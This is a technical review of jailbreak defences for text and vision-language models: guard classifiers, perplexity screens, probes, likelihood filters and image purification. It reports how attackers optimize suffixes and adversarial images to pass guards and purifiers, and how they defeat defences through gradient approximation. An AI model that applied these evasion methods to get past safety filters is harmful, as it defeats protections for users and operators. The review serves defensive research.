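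The stricter guards also reject more legitimate questions. Wang and colleagues tested guards on harmless prompts that sound toxic. Their published scores imply that WildGuard flagged at least 12% of these prompts, GuardReasoner about 10% and Llama Guard about 5%. GuardReasoner's written reasoning also caused one of the longest delays in the comparison.

High detection rates on well-known requests may overstate what guards can do. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guards on 1,445 prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, was right on 91.0% of the prompts from public benchmarks but only 33.8% of new ones. Young suspects that public test prompts had leaked into the guards' training data. The new prompts may also have been harder. In either case, a guard may protect a service less well than its benchmark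 score suggests when attackers don't take their requests from a published list.

An attacker can also optimize against the guard. Zhang and colleagues tried this on Llama Guard 3, with Llama 3.1 8B as the model behind it:

| What the search aimed for | Passed the guard | Jailbroke the model | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak only | 6.5% | 73.5% | 3.5% |
| Passing the guard only | 79% | 4% | 3.5% |
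| Both | 70% | 35% | 30% |

The guard stopped nearly all readable jailbreaks that weren't optimized to evade it. When the search optimized for both jailbreaking the model and passing the guard, overall success rose from 3.5% to 30%, less than half of the 73.5% achieved without a guard. The two goals conflict to some extent, because text that makes a request look harmless to the guard can also change how the model interprets the request. Kumar and colleagues' erase-and-check avoids much of the suffix's effect on the filter by checking the request with the suffix removed, but it has to run the filter many times per prompt.

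### Screening prompts before the guard

Even a single guard call adds a noticeable delay. Llama Guard took about half a second per prompt on an H100, a data-centre processor. The running sum needs only a little arithmetic on probabilities that the chatbot computes anyway, so Alshaalan and Rodrigues used it to decide which prompts to send to the guard. Prompts with a low score went straight to the chatbot.

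At the threshold with the best F1, this saved 22.3% of calls to the first version of Llama Guard and 16.7% of calls to the second. A higher threshold saved 42.2% and 33.8%, with the same F1 to two decimal places. The best windowed filters saved 18.2% and 13.5%.

At the higher threshold, the first version's recall fell from 0.85 to 0.82, so it missed about 20 more of the 724 attacks. The F1 score doesn't show this small loss of protection because precision rose from 0.77 to 0.81. The lower threshold might be better for a service where missed attacks matter more than false alarms.

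A larger risk is that the screen detects only suffixes. The stream contained optimized attacks and harmless prompts, but no handwritten jailbreaks. Alshaalan and Rodrigues observe that malicious requests have about the same entropy as ordinary ones until a suffix begins. A fluent role-play jailbreak could therefore score low and never reach a guard that would have caught it. An operator who already runs a guard on every prompt could make the service less safe by adding this screen.

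Screening by meaning avoids that gap. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built for its Claude models. A linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, checks every conversation for harmful content. If its score is high enough, a separate classifier also examines the conversation, and the system combines the two scores. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of conversations to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all conversations for refusal. The system used about a fortieth of the computation needed to run one large classifier on every conversation.

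*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar arrangement with two thresholds. The probe classifies inputs that score above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and a language model classifies those in between. In both designs the first check can be fairly crude, because an uncertain score leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack their system for about 1,700 hours with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The testers found one serious weakness, but no jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions. This is good evidence that the system resists human attackers, but weaker evidence that it resists optimized suffixes, which the study did not test separately. Paid testers also failed to find a jailbreak that worked on every question against an earlier version,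 which used a small classifier instead of the probe. Experts outside the paid testing programme later found such jailbreaks, using considerable effort and automated tools.

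## Why is there no simple perplexity filter for images?

A perplexity filter for text uses probabilities that a language model computes anyway. Most VLMs don't compute such probabilities for images, so a filter would need a separate model of what images look like. Such models exist and can detect small adversarial changes under favourable conditions. But their scores also depend on how smooth or busy a picture is, and the differences in smoothness among harmless pictures are larger than the change a subtle attack makes.

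### A VLM assigns an image no probability

Carlini and colleagues call the vectors that represent an image "soft tokens", because they match no entry in the vocabulary. A VLM usually outputs probabilities only for vocabulary entries, so an image vector has no NLL.

An operator can still measure the perplexity of the text that comes with the picture. But an adversarial jailbreak image can come with a plain request that has no suffix and therefore has ordinary perplexity.

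A filter for the picture itself needs a second model. The closest counterpart to a language model is PixelCNN, which goes through a picture row by row and predicts each pixel value from the ones before it:

p(image) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

A colour picture has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. Researchers usually report the mean NLL per value in base-2 logarithms, which they call bits per dimension:

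bits per dimension = −log₂ p(image) / (height × width × 3)

Each value can take 256 levels, so a model that assigned them equal probability would score 8 bits. A score of 3 bits corresponds to a perplexity of 8, the same uncertainty as a uniform choice among 8 levels.

### Small changes in a noisy picture

Camera sensors and compression add random variation to photographs. No model can predict a pixel's value down to the last few grey levels, so a slightly altered photograph is still plausible. Text has no equivalent small variation, because any change to a token replaces it with a different one.

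Carlini and colleagues measured how far their attacks had to move an image before a VLM produced the toxic phrase they wanted. They report a distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. The averages ran from 0.86 on LLaVA to 3.91 on LLaMA Adapter, two open VLMs. Dividing by the square root of the number of values gives the typical change to each one. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388, so on a scale of 255 grey levels

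0.86 / 388 × 255 ≈ 0.6

3.91 / 388 × 255 ≈ 2.6

This conversion assumes that pixel values ran from 0 to 1, which Carlini and colleagues do not state. If the software first rescaled the pixels, as is common for these encoders, the changes would be even smaller. The attacks also started from random noise rather than photographs, so the distances show how small a change was enough, but not how well it would have blended into a real picture.

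The common bound of 16/255 is much looser. If an attack changed every pixel value by the full 16 levels, the typical change would be 6 to 28 times as large as in these experiments. A change that large could be visible as mottling in a smooth area such as a clear sky. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017), the main early attempt at a likelihood test for images, describes changes of up to half that size as "barely perceptible".

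A rough calculation shows how these changes affect an image model's score. Suppose that the model's prediction errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ grey levels, and that the attack adds an independent change of typical size d to each value. The mean NLL per value then rises by

d² / (2σ²)

With σ at 5 and d at 2.6, the rise is 0.14 nats per value, or about 0.2 bits. In the earlier text example, a suffix token had an NLL of 10 instead of 3, a difference of about 10 bits. Over a whole image, 0.2 bits per value adds up to about 29,000 bits. That would be unmistakable next to the unaltered picture's score, but the filter receives only the altered picture, so the score has to be compared with those of other pictures. Larger changes are much easier to detect because d is squared. A typical change of 8 levels would add about 1.8 bits per value.

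### What a tight bound costs the attacker

Qi and colleagues optimized images under several bounds and tried each on MiniGPT-4, an open VLM, with 40 harmful instructions. They sampled ten answers to each instruction and judged the answers by hand. They also ran a text search for the same target sentences, with no requirement that the text be fluent. The success rates were:

| Input | Attacks on identity groups | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
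|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Image, bound 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Image, bound 32/255 | 70.0% | 74.4% | 87.3% | 73.3% |
| Image, bound 64/255 | 77.7% | 84.4% | 81.3% | 53.3% |
| Image, no bound | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
| Optimized text | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

The tightest bound preserved about two-thirds of the gain over an ordinary image for attacks on identity groups, but only about a quarter for disinformation, so staying close to the photograph did weaken the attack. In the last two columns, success doesn't rise steadily as the bound loosens. Judging by its percentages, the last column seems to rest on just three instructions, so chance could have a large effect on its results.

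Results were more consistent in a larger automated test, in which Qi and colleagues paired the images with 1,225 sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. With an ordinary image, 34.8% of the outputs were toxic in some way. With adversarial images, this rose to 53.6% at a bound of 16/255, 59.4% at 32/255, 67.2% at 64/255 and 66.0% with no bound. The tightest bound produced 60% of the increase seen with the unbounded image.

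Evading detection weakened text attacks far more than image attacks in 2023, when GCG suffixes stopped working before they could reliably pass a windowed perplexity filter. Jain and colleagues contrasted this with computer vision, where they would expect an optimizer to "quickly melt through the combined objective". They based that expectation on attacks against image classifiers and did not test it on VLMs. The bounds in the table also limit only how far an image can differ from a photograph, which doesn't necessarily keep its score under an image model normal.

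Still, there is a good reason to expect an image attacker to manage both. Let gᵢ be the amount by which the attacker's loss L changes per grey level of the i-th pixel value, and δᵢ the change made to that value. For small changes,

change in L ≈ g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + g₃δ₃ + …

Suppose changing one of an image's 150,528 values by one grey level changes L by only 0.0001 on average. Changing all of them by one level, each in the direction that helps, lowers L by about 15, which makes the wanted reply about three million times as likely. An attacker who also wants to keep a filter's score constant has one more equation to satisfy, and 150,528 adjustable values leave many ways to satisfy it, whereas a 20-token suffix has only 20 positions to adjust.

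### The number of possible images

Qi and colleagues also compare how many images and texts an attacker can choose from. An image of 224 by 224 pixels takes up 32 tokens in MiniGPT-4, and there are about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ such images. A dictionary of 10,000 words allows only 10¹²⁸ texts of 32 words.

The difficulty of a search depends on how common the working inputs are and whether each step shows which way to go next, not on the number of possible inputs alone. Even 10¹²⁸ texts are too many to try one at a time, so the sets of possible texts and images are both effectively endless. An attacker could match the number of possible images with a text of about 90,600 words, but this would not make GCG's task easy. Jain and colleagues point out that a longer suffix gives the search more combinations to consider, and with a fixed computing budget the result may not improve.

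The bound of 16/255 leaves at most 33 levels for each pixel value, which reduces the number of available images by a factor of about 10¹³⁴⁰⁰⁰. The attacks still kept much of their success.

### What the two searches cost

The two text optimizers, ARCA and GBDA, succeeded on 11.1% and 3.1% of the cases that Carlini and colleagues had solved by brute force. Even with ten times as many tokens to adjust, they reached only 30.6% and 9.5%. The image attack succeeded every time on every VLM tested.

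These tests had different targets. The text cases aimed to make GPT-2 produce a harmless but very rare token, while the image attack aimed to make VLMs produce toxic phrases. The results on Vicuna allow a closer comparison. When the optimizers could adjust 30 tokens after the user's question, ARCA made Vicuna produce the toxic phrase in 8% of attempts and GBDA in 1%. Images succeeded in 100% of attempts on MiniGPT-4, which uses Vicuna as its language model. Vicuna could therefore produce the toxic phrase, but the text searches mostly failed to find an input that made it do so.

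Two estimates of how much more computing text attacks need than image attacks differ widely. Qi and colleagues ran their text and image searches for the same number of steps on the same model, and the text search took about 12 times as much computing. Jain and colleagues estimated that GCG takes 100,000 to a million times as much computing as attacks in computer vision.

The estimates differ because they compare different tasks. Jain and colleagues compare GCG's 513,000 model evaluations, spread over two language models, with attacks that can change an image classifier's label using a single gradient evaluation. Making a VLM comply with many kinds of harmful request is harder, and Qi and colleagues used thousands of gradient steps for it even with an image. Their figure of 12 is closer to the ratio of computation between one text step and one image step. A text step takes more computation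 because it involves trying out candidate replacements.

Neither estimate measures how much more computation a text attack needs to match an image attack's success. The text search of Qi and colleagues ended with a higher loss than their image search did under the tightest bound, so a factor of 12 is too low for that method on that task. But a higher loss did not always mean fewer harmful answers. The optimized text beat the 16/255 image on disinformation and roughly equalled it in the automated toxicity test, at 54.8%. Qi and colleagues caution that better text optimizers might narrow the gap, and GCG soon improved on the one they had used.

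### A likelihood test for small photographs

Song and colleagues built something very close to a perplexity filter for images. They trained a PixelCNN on CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs of animals and vehicles, each only 32 by 32 pixels. To test a new image, they computed its probability and counted how many of the N training images had a probability no higher than that. If the count is T, then

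p-value = (T + 1) / (N + 1)

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. If 499 of them are at least as improbable as a new image, the new image's p-value is 500/50,001, or about 0.01. A filter that flagged every image with a p-value below 0.01 would wrongly flag about 1% of harmless images, if those images resembled the training images.

The test could detect attacks on an image classifier. Changes of up to 8 grey levels systematically lowered the images' probability under the PixelCNN, even though it was trained without any attacks or information about the classifier. The test worked especially well on attacks that made larger changes. Two attacks designed to find the smallest change that fools the classifier shifted the p-values less, but these still differed noticeably from those of clean images.

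Random changes of up to 8 levels also made images improbable enough to trigger the test, even though they lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 92% to 87%. A service using such a test would probably flag many grainy photographs taken in poor light. Song and colleagues also note that PixelCNN readily detects changes that make an image less probable, but not changes that make it more probable.

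They thought it would be hard to fool the classifier and the PixelCNN together. The two networks had been trained separately, so the changes that mislead the classifier should have little in common with those that raise the probability computed by the PixelCNN. This argument is weaker than it sounds because, if the two kinds of change are unrelated, progress towards one goal doesn't undo progress towards the other, and an attacker with many pixels to adjust can pursue both.

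Song and colleagues also used the PixelCNN to purify images by making them more probable. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) defeated this defence in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. With changes of about 8 grey levels, they cut the accuracy of a purified classifier to 9%, compared with the 46% Song and colleagues had reported. They did not test the likelihood detector, so their result isn't direct evidence that the detector fails.

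Athalye and colleagues also examined a defence for pictures of handwritten digits that replaces each input with the nearest image a generative network can produce. They found images that the network could produce but the classifier still mislabelled. An adversarial image therefore doesn't have to be unusual according to a model of ordinary images.

### Unfamiliar pictures can score as more likely

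An image filter also has to cope with the range of pictures people send. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained an image model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and then gave it photographs of house numbers, which it had never seen. They expected it to rate them as less likely than the animals and vehicles. The scores were:

| Images | Bits per dimension |
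|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, used in training | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, held back for testing | 3.464 |
| House numbers | 2.389 |
| Images of a single constant colour | 0.589 |

Lower scores mean higher likelihood, so the model assigned a higher likelihood to the unfamiliar house numbers than to the kind of photograph it was trained on. The difference is about 1.1 bits per value, about five times the 0.2 bits that the small attack added in the rough calculation above. Over a whole 32 by 32 image, it comes to about 3,300 bits.

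The house-number images had higher likelihoods as a group, so a few odd pictures did not cause the result. PixelCNN and a third type of model behaved the same way, as did Glow when Nalisnick and colleagues trained it on celebrity faces or on a much larger collection of photographs. Averaging five separately trained models made almost no difference. However, a model trained on house numbers did not rate the CIFAR-10 photographs as more likely.

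Nalisnick and colleagues explain the effect by how much the pictures vary. Pictures of house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs, but their values are less spread out. Suppose a model trained on single numbers has learned a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. Leaving out a constant, the NLL of x is x²/200. Data like the training data have an average NLL of 0.5, while data with the same mean and a standard deviation of 3 average only 0.045. The narrower data therefore score as more likely, even though the model was not trained on them. Nalisnick and colleagues confirmed that making pictures greyer, by moving their pixel values towards the middle of the scale, raised their likelihood.

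A high likelihood also doesn't make an image typical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 1,000 flips is heads every time, but anyone who saw it would suspect a trick. Similarly, a plain grey square can have a high likelihood even though it isn't a typical image.

A threshold chosen on photographs would therefore tend to flag gravel and foliage and pass cartoons, screenshots and scanned pages. An attacker who starts from a plain picture could change it a good deal before the filter flagged it. Changes with a typical size of 2.6 levels are hardest to predict when they look like random noise, and even then a model adjusted to noise of that strength would need only about 3.4 bits per value to describe them. A plain square with such changes would score about the same as an average CIFAR-10 photograph. The filter could also flag images that score as too likely,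 but then it would block many harmless diagrams and documents.

Nalisnick and colleagues point to other work that recognized unfamiliar images by using different scores or by including examples of such images in training. They therefore don't conclude that image models are useless for detection. But those methods are more complex than a perplexity threshold, and they address unfamiliar kinds of images rather than images that someone has optimized to evade them.

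### Images made of discrete tokens

Some models, such as Apertus 1.5, receive images as discrete tokens, or numbered codes. Chameleon, which Meta introduced in 2024, both reads and generates images this way. A model trained to predict image codes as well as words computes a probability for each code, so an operator can calculate an image's perplexity with the same formula as for text.

Discrete image tokens would make the score easy to compute, but they probably wouldn't remove the other obstacles. The PixelCNN that Nalisnick and colleagues tested already assigned a probability to each of the 256 levels a pixel value can take, and it still rated pictures of house numbers as more likely than the photographs it was trained on. A smooth picture will tend to be easier to predict than a busy one, even when both are represented as discrete tokens.

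Converting an image into codes could hinder the attack more than it helps the filter. A change of a few grey levels often leaves a block's code the same, so the language model receives the same input as it would from the original picture. The conversion also interrupts the gradient, because codes change in discrete steps.

Athalye and colleagues give a reason not to rely on this. They broke a defence called thermometer encoding, which converts each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros and also blocks the gradient. When its developers tested it with their own attack, which changed pixels by up to about 8 levels, an image classifier kept 50% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 0% by calculating gradients through a smooth approximation of the conversion. A learned image tokenizer is more complicated than this fixed rule, so the same approach might work less well on it. But the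 pixels that go into the tokenizer still vary almost continuously, so the attacker doesn't have to search code by code as GCG does.

### Is there a trade-off between jailbreaking and stealth?

Kao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Great Contradiction Showdown*, argue that attacks on VLMs face a fundamental trade-off between success and stealth. If they were right, every effective image would leave a trace for some filter to find. Their argument uses Fano's inequality, a result from information theory about how well anyone can guess a hidden value from limited evidence. Let X be the harmful response the attacker wants, drawn from a set of M possibilities, and let I be the number of bits of information about X in the text and image together. If H(X) is the uncertainty about X in bits, then

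P(failure) ≥ (H(X) − I − 1) / log₂ M

Kao and colleagues illustrate this with a list of about 1,730 forbidden words and phrases, for which log₂ M is about 10.8. If H(X) is 10 bits and the inputs carry 4 bits of information about X, the attack must fail at least 5/10.8, or 46%, of the time. The inequality is sound, and it expresses the sensible idea that a model can't give the answer the attacker wants unless the input indicates what that answer is.

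The inequality's link to stealth is much weaker. In an attack with an optimized image, the user can type the harmful request in plain words, so the text carries nearly all the information about the answer the user wants. The image only has to stop the model from refusing, and the inequality puts no limit on how inconspicuous such an image can be.

Kao and colleagues connect information to detectability through the entropy gap, which is the difference between the entropies of two parts of an image. Entropy measures how evenly the pixel values are spread over the 256 levels. They state that closing the gap minimizes the information in the input, but their proof only gives an upper bound on that information, and the bound doesn't depend on the gap alone. An image with no gap can have room for more information than one with a large gap. For example, two halves with entropies of 7 bits each have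 no gap and a sum of 14 bits, while halves with 7 and 3 bits have a gap of 4 bits and a sum of 10.

Their experiments don't show a consistent trade-off between stealth and effectiveness either. They built a detector that divides an image along lines at several angles and records the largest entropy gap. The detector's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.99 on HADES, an attack that combines harmful pictures with written text. On their own attack, which uses an image generator to work the text into a natural-looking scene, it was between 0.45 and 0.62, close to chance. This stealthier attack obtained unsafe answers from LLaVA 39% of the time, compared with 36% for the optimized images of Qi and colleagues and 34% for no attack. On ChatGPT, it and HADES both succeeded about 1% of the time. Only the Gemini result suggests that stealth made the attack less effective, with a success rate of 17% against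 25% for HADES.

The detector also flagged 88.2% of harmless images with scattered black and white specks, until Kao and colleagues added a smoothing step that cut the rate to 0.4%. They did not test the detector on photographs with optimized pixel changes. Changes spread evenly over a whole photograph should affect both sides of any dividing line about equally, so they probably wouldn't produce a detectable entropy gap.

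## Can purification remove an adversarial pattern from an image?

Purification can disrupt an adversarial pattern enough to stop many attacks, and it doesn't require detecting them first. A generative model rebuilds the image, much as paraphrasing rewords a prompt. Like paraphrasing, purification can at best restore the VLM's normal behaviour. It can also destroy small details, and an attacker who optimizes the image through the purifier can recover some of the attack's lost success rate.

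### How DiffPure works

Most recent purifiers use a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove random noise from pictures. To generate a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which starts partway through this process, from a noisy copy of the picture it receives. The first step makes that copy:

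xₜ = √αₜ x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) η

Here x₀ is the received picture, and η is random noise drawn separately for every pixel value from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. As t rises from 0 to 1, αₜ falls from 1 towards 0, so the copy contains more noise and less of the picture. In the second step, the diffusion model removes the noise until t is back at 0, and the VLM receives the result. DiffPure doesn't need examples of attacks or changes to the VLM.

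Suppose pixel values run from −1 to 1, so one unit is about 128 grey levels. If √(1 − αₜ) is 0.5, the weight on the picture is about 0.87. Relative to the picture, the noise then has a standard deviation of 0.5/0.87, or about 0.58 units, which is 74 grey levels and much larger than an adversarial change of 16 levels. The diffusion model has to fill in most of the fine detail from what it learned about ordinary pictures, which don't contain the attacker's pattern.

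The main design choice is how much noise to add. Too little leaves the adversarial pattern in place, and too much removes the picture's meaning (*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, 2023). According to *LightPure* (2024), 7.5% to 15% of the full noising process is enough, depending on the dataset. On a standard schedule, this is a √(1 − αₜ) of about 0.25 to 0.46. *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022) uses the received image to guide the denoising, which limits random changes to the content. But the received image also contains the attacker's pattern, so relying on it too heavily could bring the pattern back.

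Nie and colleagues prove that as the noise increases, the probability distributions of clean and adversarial images move closer together. The theorem doesn't establish how much difference remains at a noise level that preserves the picture, and it can be large. For example, suppose a pattern changes each of an image's 150,528 values by 16 levels, and the added noise has a standard deviation of 74 levels. Someone who knew both the original picture and the pattern could combine the evidence from all the values and detect the pattern at about 84 standard deviations above chance, so the noise hides the pattern without erasing it. The diffusion model isn't trained to restore the pattern, but a pattern that resembles real image content might survive.

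### DiffPure on jailbreak images

Qi and colleagues tested DiffPure on their jailbreak images for MiniGPT-4, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the diffusion model. They repeated their automated toxicity test, in which 34.8% of outputs were toxic with an ordinary picture. With the attack images, the shares were:

| Attack image | Not purified | √(1 − αₜ) = 0.25 | √(1 − αₜ) = 0.5 | √(1 − αₜ) = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
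| Bound 16/255 | 53.6% | 49.8% | 37.5% | 48.1% |
| Bound 32/255 | 59.4% | 48.8% | 32.7% | 36.1% |
| Bound 64/255 | 67.2% | 29.9% | 37.1% | 39.3% |
| No bound | 66.0% | 33.8% | 32.8% | 31.0% |

The middle noise level worked well on all four images, bringing toxicity to within 3 percentage points of the ordinary picture's. Qi and colleagues describe all three levels as effective, but this overstates the results for the most subtle attack, the 16/255 image. There, the lightest noise removed only about a fifth of the increase in toxicity, and the heaviest removed less than a third.

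The smallest change was the hardest to remove, which is surprising because noise should mask a small pattern more easily than a large one. This may be because an image with small changes is still close to a real photograph, so the diffusion model may treat what remains of the pattern as ordinary texture. The unbounded attack started from random noise instead of a photograph, so its image looked nothing like the diffusion model's training images, and denoising probably changed it drastically.

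That explanation doesn't fit every result. The lightest noise worked much better on the 64/255 image than on the 32/255 image, although both were made from the same panda photograph. Qi and colleagues seem to have used one image per bound, so some of the differences may be specific to those images. They also don't report results for a purified panda photograph that never had the adversarial pattern. Heavy noise can turn the panda into a rather different picture, which might affect how toxic the outputs are, so we can't tell how much of the 48.1% came from the surviving pattern.

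Qi and colleagues warn that an adaptive attack might defeat DiffPure. They also point out that purification protects only models that a company runs as a service, because someone who has downloaded an open model can leave the purifier out.

### Adding noise until the image's features settle

A fixed noise level may be too strong for one picture and too weak for another. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffCAP, which chooses the level separately for each image. DiffCAP repeatedly adds a little noise, converts the picture into a feature vector with a vision encoder, and compares that vector with the previous one. When their cosine similarity (a measure of how closely their directions agree) reaches 0.96, DiffCAP stops adding noise and a diffusion model cleans the picture.

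DiffCAP is based on the idea that an adversarial pattern makes an image's features unstable, so they change quickly until added noise masks the pattern. To choose the threshold, Fu and colleagues added noise to 100 pairs of clean and attacked images until the two groups' similarity scores were statistically indistinguishable. DiffCAP needed about a third as many diffusion steps as DiffPure and took 1.1 seconds per image, compared with 2.3 for DiffPure.

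They mostly tested attacks that make a VLM misdescribe images or answer questions about them incorrectly. The table shows results for LLaVA 1.5 with changes of up to 4/255. The caption score, CIDEr, measures agreement with human-written captions. TextVQA asks questions about text in photographs, such as signs and labels. JPEG-DL is a trainable form of JPEG compression.

| Defence | Captions, clean images | Captions, attacked | TextVQA, clean images | TextVQA, attacked |
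|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 3.1 | 37.1% | 0% |
| JPEG-DL | 113.3 | 77.2 | 34.6% | 21.1% |
| DiffPure | 106.5 | 105.0 | 20.9% | 22.2% |
| DiffCAP | 120.4 | 116.9 | 28.3% | 28.9% |

Both diffusion methods almost completely restored the captions. At 16/255 they still scored 100.0 and 109.7, while JPEG-DL fell to 5.0. For attacks above 4/255, however, Fu and colleagues set a minimum amount of noise for DiffCAP to add. A real defender doesn't know the attacker's bound, so they would have to apply that minimum to every image.

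The DiffCAP paper includes only a small jailbreak test, which used the attack of Qi and colleagues at 16/255 on MiniGPT-4 and counted harmful answers to 40 requests. The model gave 24 with the attack image, 14 after DiffCAP had purified it, and 16 with a clean image. This suggests that DiffCAP can undo a jailbreak, but the model still answered about a third of the harmful requests after purification.

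Fu and colleagues also prove that, with enough noise, a classifier will most likely give the attacked picture the same label as the original. If δ is the adversarial change, the noise must satisfy

σ > 2‖δ‖ / (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise relative to the picture, and ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The classifier must give a noisy copy of the clean picture the right label with probability at least p₁, and any other label with probability at most p₂. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve. With p₁ at 90% and p₂ at 10%, σ must exceed 0.78 times ‖δ‖. If an attack changes all 150,528 values by 4 levels, ‖δ‖ is about 1,550, so the noise would need a standard deviation of about 1,200 grey levels. That is nearly five times the range from black to white, and no classifier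 could recognize a picture under that much noise. The theorem therefore can't explain why DiffCAP works against attacks of this size.

### Adding noise and leaving it in

*Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) purifies images without a diffusion model, and the purified image is noisier than the attacked one. The method relies on the VLM's attention, measured by how strongly the first token of the answer attends to each visual token. Adversarial images change this attention. Adding random noise to such an image usually doesn't correct the answer, but it moves the attention closer to what the clean image would produce.

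F3 therefore makes a noisy copy of the received image and records the attention that the copy produces. It then calculates a gradient that shows how to change the original image's pixels to bring the attention it produces closer to the copy's. It changes the pixels in that direction by up to 32/255, with larger changes where the gradient is larger.

On InstructBLIP, an open VLM, an attack lowered the score on questions about images from 76.0 to 24.9. Random noise of up to 32/255 raised it only to 31.3, but F3 raised it to 54.7, so the direction of the changes matters. F3 also lowered the score on clean images from 76.0 to 63.3, a large loss for a service that rarely receives attacks. In a direct comparison, DiffPure restored accuracy to 61.6 and F3 to 52.5, but answering took about 50 times as long with DiffPure as with no defence, and about four times as long with F3.

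The researchers didn't test F3 on jailbreaks, and their adaptive results are hard to interpret. On the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5, F3 scored 60.2 against an adaptive attack and 54.9 against an ordinary one, although knowing about the defence shouldn't make an attack weaker. The adaptive attack's smaller bound, 8/255 instead of 16/255, may explain the difference. The attack also ran for only 20 steps, which may have been too few to produce the strongest image.

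Another defence changes the visual tokens instead of the pixels. In *Localize and Neutralize*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) blanked short runs of visual tokens from an attack image on Qwen2-VL. Most runs made little difference, but blanking certain ones sharply reduced the attack's success. Their defence uses a gradient to find the most influential tokens and replaces them with zeros. It reduced attack success to near zero in tests that included jailbreaks, and added little computing time. An attacker who knew about the defence might spread the pattern's influence over more tokens.

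### JPEG compression and other cheap transformations

Saving a picture as a JPEG takes far less computation than running a diffusion model, and it also removes some small changes. JPEG divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of patterns, from smooth to rapidly varying. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. With a step of 10, a strength of 23 becomes 20. If an attack raises the strength to 24, it still rounds to 20 and the change disappears. But if the attack raises it to 26, it rounds to 30, so a change of 3 becomes a change of 10.

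An attacker can allow for compression by searching for an image that still works after it. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-VL-8B, a recent open VLM, with 126 TextVQA photographs altered by up to 8/255. When the attacks allowed for JPEG qualities of 60 to 95, compressing the images at quality 20 kept accuracy at 66.9%. Adding an attack that allowed for qualities down to 10 lowered accuracy to 57.1%. This was still far above the 22.8% without a defence, but the attacker had planned for a wide range of qualities rather than the exact one used.

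Lin and colleagues also cite a larger recovery by PRAC, an attack on AI shopping agents. JPEG compression at quality 75 cut PRAC's success rate on Qwen3-VL from 93.3% to 21.6%, but optimizing the images with the compression included raised it to 53.3%.

Other fast transformations reduce the number of levels a pixel value can take, add random noise, or randomly resize and pad the picture. In the F3 study, adaptive attacks reduced LLaVA's score from 76.2 to 43.1 when the defense was random resizing and padding, and to 33.0 when it was JPEG compression. These transformations can help against attackers who haven't planned for them, but they are simple and public, so an attacker can easily include them in the search for an adversarial pattern.

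### The loss of small print

Blurring interferes with reading small text much more than with captioning, because a dog on a beach is recognizable without fine detail. On clean pictures, DiffPure lowered LLaVA's accuracy on general questions from 74.5% to 67.3%, but it cut accuracy on TextVQA, which tests reading text in images, by almost half.

Resizing can cause much of the damage. Many diffusion models work on pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, so a purifier may first shrink the input to that size. In a photograph 1,024 pixels wide, letters 20 pixels high shrink to 5, and the diffusion model has to fill in much of their shape. Lin and colleagues compared shrinking with cutting the picture into overlapping tiles and purifying each at full resolution. With the same purifier, shrinking lowered Qwen3-VL's accuracy on clean TextVQA pictures by 35.7 percentage points, while tiling lowered it by 4.0.

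The lower figure required purifying each picture 20 times with different noise and taking the most common answer. A single attempt lost 10.8 points on average. Each attempt took about 1.4 seconds, so running 20 in sequence would take about 28 seconds, plus the time to answer the question 20 times. On an older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, tiling was still much better than shrinking, but it lost about 26 points. A service that reads receipts or medicine labels couldn't accept such a loss on every picture to stop rare attacks.

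### Why failed attacks on purifiers can mislead

To attack through a purifier, an attacker needs to know how changing the original pixels affects the VLM's reply to the purified image. This requires a gradient through the entire purification. The gradient is hard to compute for diffusion because denoising takes many steps, and a straightforward calculation keeps all of them in memory. The noise also differs on every run, so a pixel change that helps the attack once may not help the next time.

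These obstacles can make a defence look stronger than it is. An attack may fail because its gradients are wrong, even though a working adversarial image exists. Athalye and colleagues got past such obstacles in PixelDefend and several other defences by approximating the gradients and, for randomised defences, averaging over many draws.

Nie and colleagues anticipated the memory problem. To attack DiffPure, they calculated gradients by solving a second equation, which avoids storing every denoising step. In their tests, DiffPure beat the best classifiers trained on adversarial examples by up to 5.44 percentage points on CIFAR-10. But *ADBM* (2024) reports that later researchers found this attack flawed, and that those researchers' improved attacks were still too weak. One didn't compute the full gradient, and another used too few steps or random draws.

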